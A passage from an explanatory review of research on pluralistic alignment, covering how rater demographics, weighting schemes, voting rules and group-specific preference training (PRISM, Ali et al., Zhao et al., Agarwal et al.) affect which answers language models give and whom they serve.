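In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for the whole population. They drew a panel of Americans at random and picked the one of the 21 models that its members had rated highest on average. They then measured how well this model suited other Americans, using its average rating and how often people who saw it rated it best. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative sample, and with panels of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and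 over.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. One reason is that each participant rated only some of the models. In a panel of ten, only about six people rated any given model, so one unusual person could decide the result.

Panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. Panels of men made worse choices for the American population than representative panels of the same size. Kirk and colleagues specifically mention this harm to outsiders for panels of men and panels of white people, but not for the panels of older people.

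Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. Most of the American sample is white, and a more uniform panel may identify the majority's favourite more reliably. Judging panels only by the population average would therefore make excluding everyone else look like an improvement.

No single model could have satisfied most people. Averaged across American participants, even the most popular model was rated best in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. With four models on the screen, 25% would be expected by chance, but people still usually preferred one of the other three. If they had seen all 21 models, the share could only have been lower.

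The simulation gave similar results for the United Kingdom and when the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates. But the samples are small, and the groups talked about different subjects, so a panel may have chosen the model that was best at answering that panel's questions. The simulation also used existing models instead of training new ones, and these may have differed less than models trained on each group's labels would.

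### Weighting the raters to match the population

Researchers and developers could change either who counts or how they combine the judgements. In the example with X and Y, the options lead to these results:

| What the assistant gives | Majority gets its choice | Minority gets its choice | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to all (pooled labels) | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Y to all (equal weight for each group) | 30% | 80% | 40% |
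| X half the time, Y half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X to the majority, Y to the minority | 70% | 80% | 72% |

The last row is best for everyone, but it depends on knowing each user's group and on the groups differing as sharply as they do here. In PRISM, adding demographics made predictions of people's choices slightly worse.

The most familiar remedy is to weight raters so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This corrects for whom a company hired, and it is worth doing when the raters are as unrepresentative as OpenAssistant's. The best evidence for weighting is that PRISM's representative panels served the population better than panels of men did, although they did not do better than panels of white people.

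Weighting raters to match the population doesn't protect a minority from being outvoted. If the group that prefers Y makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the raters, correcting its weight lowers X's share of the vote from 67.5% to 60%, and X still wins.

Large weights also make results less precise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters belong to a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Each must count ten times as much as they would without weighting, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as an unweighted one of 377 people. Wu and Bodhwani note that dividing people by age, gender and religion at once makes the groups even smaller.

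The developer must also know who the raters are. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the idea behind citizens' assemblies, which select members by lottery so that they resemble the population. It uses PRISM because public preference data rarely include the raters' demographics in such detail.

No method of weighting raters can turn careless answers into real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that researchers should check whether labels express real opinions before deciding how to combine them. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The choice of whose labels to discard can therefore change the results substantially, though contradicting oneself is better evidence of carelessness than disagreeing with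 others.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another proposal judges an assistant by the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues suggested this for language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. The aim is

choose the assistant that maximises the lowest average reward of any group

In the example, if the assistant always gives X, people in the minority get the answer they prefer 20% of the time. If it always gives Y, people in the majority get theirs 30% of the time. Giving each answer half the time raises the rate for the worse-off group to 50%, the highest possible without knowing who is asking, but lowers the average across everyone from 60% to 50%.

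Under this rule, the assistant would give each answer half the time whatever the size of the minority. If the minority were 1% of the population, the average would be 50% instead of 69.5%, and 99 people in 100 would get their choice less often for the sake of one. Supporters could reply that this is the purpose of the rule, and that a small group that depends on an answer should not lose it because few others need it. That argument is persuasive for the Pell Grant but much less so for a preference about bullet points.

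The strongest evidence here for looking at groups separately comes from PRISM, where panels of white people raised the average while making others worse off. But this requires first deciding which groups count. With dozens of small groups, the one that appears worst off may just have the noisiest ratings.

Comparing the groups is hard too, because adding 10 points to every score in one group's reward model does not change which answers it predicts they will prefer, but can change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore needs a common measure, such as how often members of each group get the answer they would have chosen.

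### Other voting rules

Developers could also replace the Borda count with a different voting rule. In 2023, OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings using a variant of a method devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. The original method accepts the most one-sided pairwise result first, then the next most one-sided, and so on, skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted.

With the five raters above, the method accepts that B beats C and that A beats both, so A wins, as it would if C had never been on the list. The method also keeps near-copies of an answer from changing the outcome, which is useful because language models can produce many similar answers. A Borda count lacks this protection. Adding a copy of C that every rater ranks just below the original raises B's count from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves A's at 0.60.

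The drawback is that A wins even though two of the five raters like it least. Tideman's method follows majority preferences more consistently than a Borda count, so a minority is less likely to get a compromise. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and it works best when several people rank the same answers, which is rare in preference data.

Huang and colleagues selected principles for a chatbot by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which gives minorities more power. If a majority group makes 80% of the choices and favours X over Y 70% of the time, while the minority favours X only 20% of the time, X gets 60% of all choices. But X scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and Y scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so Y wins. When Stray and colleagues looked for political answers that both sides approved of, a balanced answer usually won. That is the most encouraging evidence for rules of this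 kind, but the result depends on someone writing an answer that both groups can accept.

The voting rule may matter less for choosing the best model than these examples suggest. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's models in several ways and found that the top and bottom of the ranking stayed fairly stable, while the order in the middle changed. But model rankings average over many subjects, so they could stay the same even if different rules selected different answers on abortion or religion.

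### When one standard is right

All these remedies assume that an assistant should reflect differences between groups, which isn't always true. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer that gets the dose of a medicine wrong, a developer should correct the answer, whatever weight those raters have. PRISM's participants broadly agreed that an assistant should be factual, so a shared standard of accuracy also respects what most of them asked for. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani say that a model that nearly always gives the same answer can be entirely appropriate when people strongly agree.

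OpenAI, for example, imposed such a standard in its instructions to InstructGPT raters. Under those instructions, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. A rater's politics should not affect that judgement.

Kirk and colleagues extend the argument beyond facts and ask whether some preferences should count at all. For example, people may want an assistant that behaves like a human, despite evidence that this can harm them. Deciding who may overrule a preference is difficult. Chalkidis found that developers mostly set the goals themselves, and that later documents dropped the early papers' concerns about developers having so much authority.

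Requiring accuracy also leaves some questions open. In its documents for Gemini, Google calls for neutral answers based on "authoritative, consensus facts", and for several perspectives where there is no consensus, but people disagree about which subjects belong in which category. Two accurate answers can also serve people very differently. For example, the college chatbot could leave out the Pell Grant without saying anything false.

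## Experiments that train models on one group's labels

Researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different group's labels, and compare how the copies behave. This tests whether differences in the labels affect the finished assistant. Two groups can label the same answers differently without changing the assistant much, because the differences may be too small to affect training, or what the model learned earlier may outweigh them.

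### What Americans and Germans saw in the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate five answers each on five scales, producing 27,375 ratings. People rated how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped about gender, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, and helpful. The study appeared at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

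All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a small uncensored model, which the researchers chose because it would produce offensive text. For some answers, they told it to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so unlike in PRISM, no group could affect its ratings by choosing the subject.

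A regression then compared groups while holding the other recorded characteristics constant. These are the differences that reached statistical significance:

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Scale | Change in the odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxic | −18% | 35% |
| Men (women) | Stereotyped | −21% | 35% |
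| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitive and open | +28% | 46% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotionally aware | +27% | 46% |
| Black (white) | Sensitive and open | +58% | 51% |
| Black (white) | Emotionally aware | +44% | 49% |
| Aged 51–60 (18–30) | Helpful | −41% | 28% |

The paper describes men as rating answers 18% less toxic than women do, but the figure is a change in odds. It would mean that about five fewer men than women in every hundred call an answer toxic, as the last column shows. The seven differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because all of them reached the 1% significance level and fewer than one of the regressions' 70 coefficients would be expected to do so by chance.

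Black participants gave higher ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness, but not clearly higher ones for helpfulness, toxicity or stereotyping, so a general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain their results.

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the countries are the same. For toxicity, the national gap could be as large as the gap between men and women. Germans also read the answers in translation, so an effect of language could have cancelled out an effect of country.

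### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train uncensored versions of seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared training on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked each as emotionally aware or not.

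Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings did so about 5 points more often than training on Black participants'. In each comparison, the stricter group's ratings led to the better score. Women had called more answers toxic, and liberals and white participants had judged emotional awareness more strictly.

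The models differed only in the quality that people had rated. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

The groups' tastes may not have caused all of these gaps. The method trains on pairs of answers, one rated higher than the other, so a gap should not appear just because one group rates all answers more strictly. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or their training sets must have differed in other ways.

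One such way is chance differences in which answers each group rated. The 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings, spread at random over 1,761 answers. A set of white participants' ratings of the same size would have missed about two thirds of the answers that Black participants rated. Averaging over the seven models doesn't remove this effect, because all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings. The gender comparison is less affected, because men and women each rated most of the answers. A good check would be to repeatedly split the raters into two random groups, retrain the models, and count how often a gap of 0.05 appears.

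The groups also differed in ways other than the characteristic used to define them. Only 563 participants lived in the United States, but 748 were white, so many of the white participants were German. Black participants were probably mostly American. The regression adjusts for country, but matching the number of ratings does not.

Higher scores for emotional awareness also don't mean that everyone would find the answers more emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by a single standard, so its scores couldn't reflect the higher ratings for emotional awareness that Black participants and conservatives had given the original answers. In the earlier tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, open models' ratings matched those of white people best. If the same is true of GPT-4o-mini, it would favour the model trained on white participants' ratings. The researchers found 85% agreement between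 the scores and two human experts on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whose standard the scores follow.

### How much the technical choices mattered

In the same study, the researchers varied how they collected, combined and used the ratings. The table compares the resulting gaps between models with the gaps between groups, all on scales from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Gap in toxicity | Gap in emotional awareness |
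|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | Not tested |
| All ratings or the majority verdict | 0.084 | Not tested |
| All ratings or unanimous verdicts only | 0.203 | Not tested |
| Direct preference optimisation or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

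GRPO, the alternative training method, has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. (The "group" in its full name, Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a group of answers, not people.)

For toxicity, the training method and the way disagreement between raters was handled mattered two to six times as much as the raters' gender. The choice of rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender. For emotional awareness, the gaps between political and ethnic groups were almost as large as the gap between training methods. Ali and colleagues' summary that technical choices had stronger effects than demographics therefore holds mainly for toxicity.

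The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with untrained models, while training on majority verdicts reduced it by 0.158. The larger reduction may come partly from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 majority verdicts. Unanimous verdicts covered only about 15% of the answers.

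The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating. But averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The benefit may have come from the finer gradation of the labels rather than from the record of who disagreed.

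Lowering toxicity is also a different goal from representing everyone. If women consider a blunt joke toxic and men don't, a model that never makes the joke gets the best toxicity score but follows the women's standard.

### Training on opinions from surveys

Ali and colleagues' raters judged how toxic or considerate an answer was. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues later trained models directly on opinions that divide groups, in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026). They started from Pew Research Center surveys and covered 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model rewrote each survey question as something a user might ask and wrote replies arguing for each of the survey's options. For each group, the preferred answer was the reply that took the group's most common position, and the rejected answer was one that took any other position.

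The researchers trained four small models on each group's pairs and tested them on 265 new questions. Where groups' most common positions differed, the untrained models favoured a given group's position 29% of the time. After direct preference optimisation, they favoured their own group's position 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time. The models had therefore learned something specific to the group, and not just to favour popular opinions.

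Simply telling a model which group to speak for had little effect, with rates of 30% and 28%. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) similarly found that prompting reward models to favour a target group's preferences was not enough to fix their poor match with several groups.

The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. The models started out closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and training on Democrats' answers also brought the larger gain. The gain for women was about three times as large as the gain for men.

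Training on opinions also changed the models' manner. Zhao and colleagues gave the models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' opinions affirmed the poster less than before in all four cases, and models trained on Democrats' opinions affirmed the poster more in three of the four. In the examples the researchers examined, the Democrat-trained model was also more critical of what the poster had done, so the added affirmation was not simply flattery. A reader comparing the two replies might call this a difference in tone, although it came from labels about contested values.

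This experiment tested the effect of group labels under conditions that favour a large effect. The researchers kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers were not all the same. They also made each group look unanimous. If 40% of Republicans chose one option and 35% chose another, the training data always treated the first option as the Republican preference. Ordinary preference data contain far more disagreement. The researchers also trained each model only once per group, so some of the differences between groups may come from chance in training.

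The usual method of training, which contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, partly erased the national differences in the labels. Agarwal and colleagues compared their survey-trained country models with GLOBE, a separate international study of cultural values such as deference to authority and planning for the future. Training brought the models closer to their countries' profiles, reducing the average error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. But the models showed only about 18% of the variation found between the countries. Training them only to imitate the preferred answers preserved 30%.

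### Whether opinions carry over from neutral conversations

If raters' cultures influence even their choices about recipes and travel, a model might pick up their political opinions from those choices. Two researchers tested this on PRISM in an informal experiment posted on an online forum. They trained four copies of a very small Qwen model, one for each country, on choices by participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 pairs per country. They used only unguided conversations, leaving out those about values and controversies. They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

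The models did not reliably match the country whose labels they were trained on better than they matched the other three. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. None of these gaps was clearly different from zero.

Four identical models would have produced almost the same pattern. All four copies matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.70 to 0.72. With those scores, any copy trained on American or British raters will seem to match its raters' country better than the others, and any copy trained on Chilean or Mexican raters will seem to match it worse. The opinions the model acquired before this training seem to have outweighed anything it learned from the raters.

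The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks, but only three of the 22 measured features differed reliably. A classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which model had written a text 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two models trained on different samples of Americans might differ as much.

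The experiment is too small to rule out such a transfer in general. The model had half a billion parameters, and PRISM's candidate answers were similar, so raters had little chance to reveal their culture. Some of the unguided conversations may also not have been neutral.

Older work on a reward model suggests why opinions might fail to carry over. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) used the reward model for Starling, a 2023 chat model, to score each country as the answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely followed how favourably Americans rated the countries in Gallup polls (correlation 0.85 with the 2023 poll). But the chat model trained with these rewards did not share the ranking and stayed close to the model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model's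 opinions on a subject have little influence on the chat model if training prompts don't raise that subject.

### What changed in earlier chat models

Ryan and colleagues also compared several early chat models, built on Llama 2 and the first Mistral model, with their versions from before and during alignment training. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows at which stage differences between populations arose.

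In one test, models had to guess the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. Before alignment, they succeeded in only about 5% to 8% of games, with little difference between the three dialects. After alignment, they did better with all three, but the largest gap between dialects had grown from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17. In one Mistral version, accuracy rose by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Nearly all of this change happened while the model was learning to imitate example answers. The later training on preferences changed much less, so raters' choices were not the main cause.

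Alignment mostly improved reading comprehension in nine languages, even though developers had focused on English. The training data for one model, Tülu 2, was 13% non-English. Results were mixed on a second test, which required finding an answer in a passage, and all the models got worse at it in Bengali.

Alignment also moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in some other countries. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers matched Nigerian survey responses more closely than American ones, by 2.5 percentage points. Afterwards they matched the American responses more closely, by 3.5 points. The American lead grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China, but did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia.

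Three of the four chat models learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, so the results can't simply be attributed to American raters. The models also differed in their example answers, prompts and training methods. Comparing released models can show that alignment changed something, but showing that the labels caused the change requires an experiment that changes only the labels.

### Whether people prefer the model their group trained

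When researchers decide which labels each copy of a model receives, a reliable difference between the copies must come from the labels. The experiments by Ali and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues therefore support the claim that who labels the data affects how a model behaves. They don't show that women prefer the model trained on women's ratings, because in both studies automatic scorers, not users from each group, evaluated the trained models' answers.

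Agarwal and colleagues ran the closest test with real people, asking participants which answer was more typical of their country's values. Indian participants picked the model trained on Indian survey data over the original model 72% of the time, and Japanese participants picked theirs 71% of the time. The figure for Brazil was 58%, which could be chance. The researchers asked this instead of which answer participants liked more because the participants were mostly young and male and might not have shared their country's typical values.

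A second test compared the survey-trained models with models trained on choices in Community Alignment. Indians judged the survey-trained model more typical 62% of the time, while Brazilians were evenly split. At least in India, survey answers about how people should live may therefore reflect more of the country's values than people's choices among everyday answers do.

PRISM-X asked people which model they preferred, but it compared pooled training with personal training and did not train separate models for men and women or for different countries.

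A direct test would need people from both groups to judge both models without knowing which was which. Suppose that women choose the model trained on women's ratings 62% of the time and men choose it 58% of the time. Women's ratings would then have mostly produced a model that both groups prefer, and only the difference of 4 percentage points would reflect the group. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take about 2,300 independent choices from each group.
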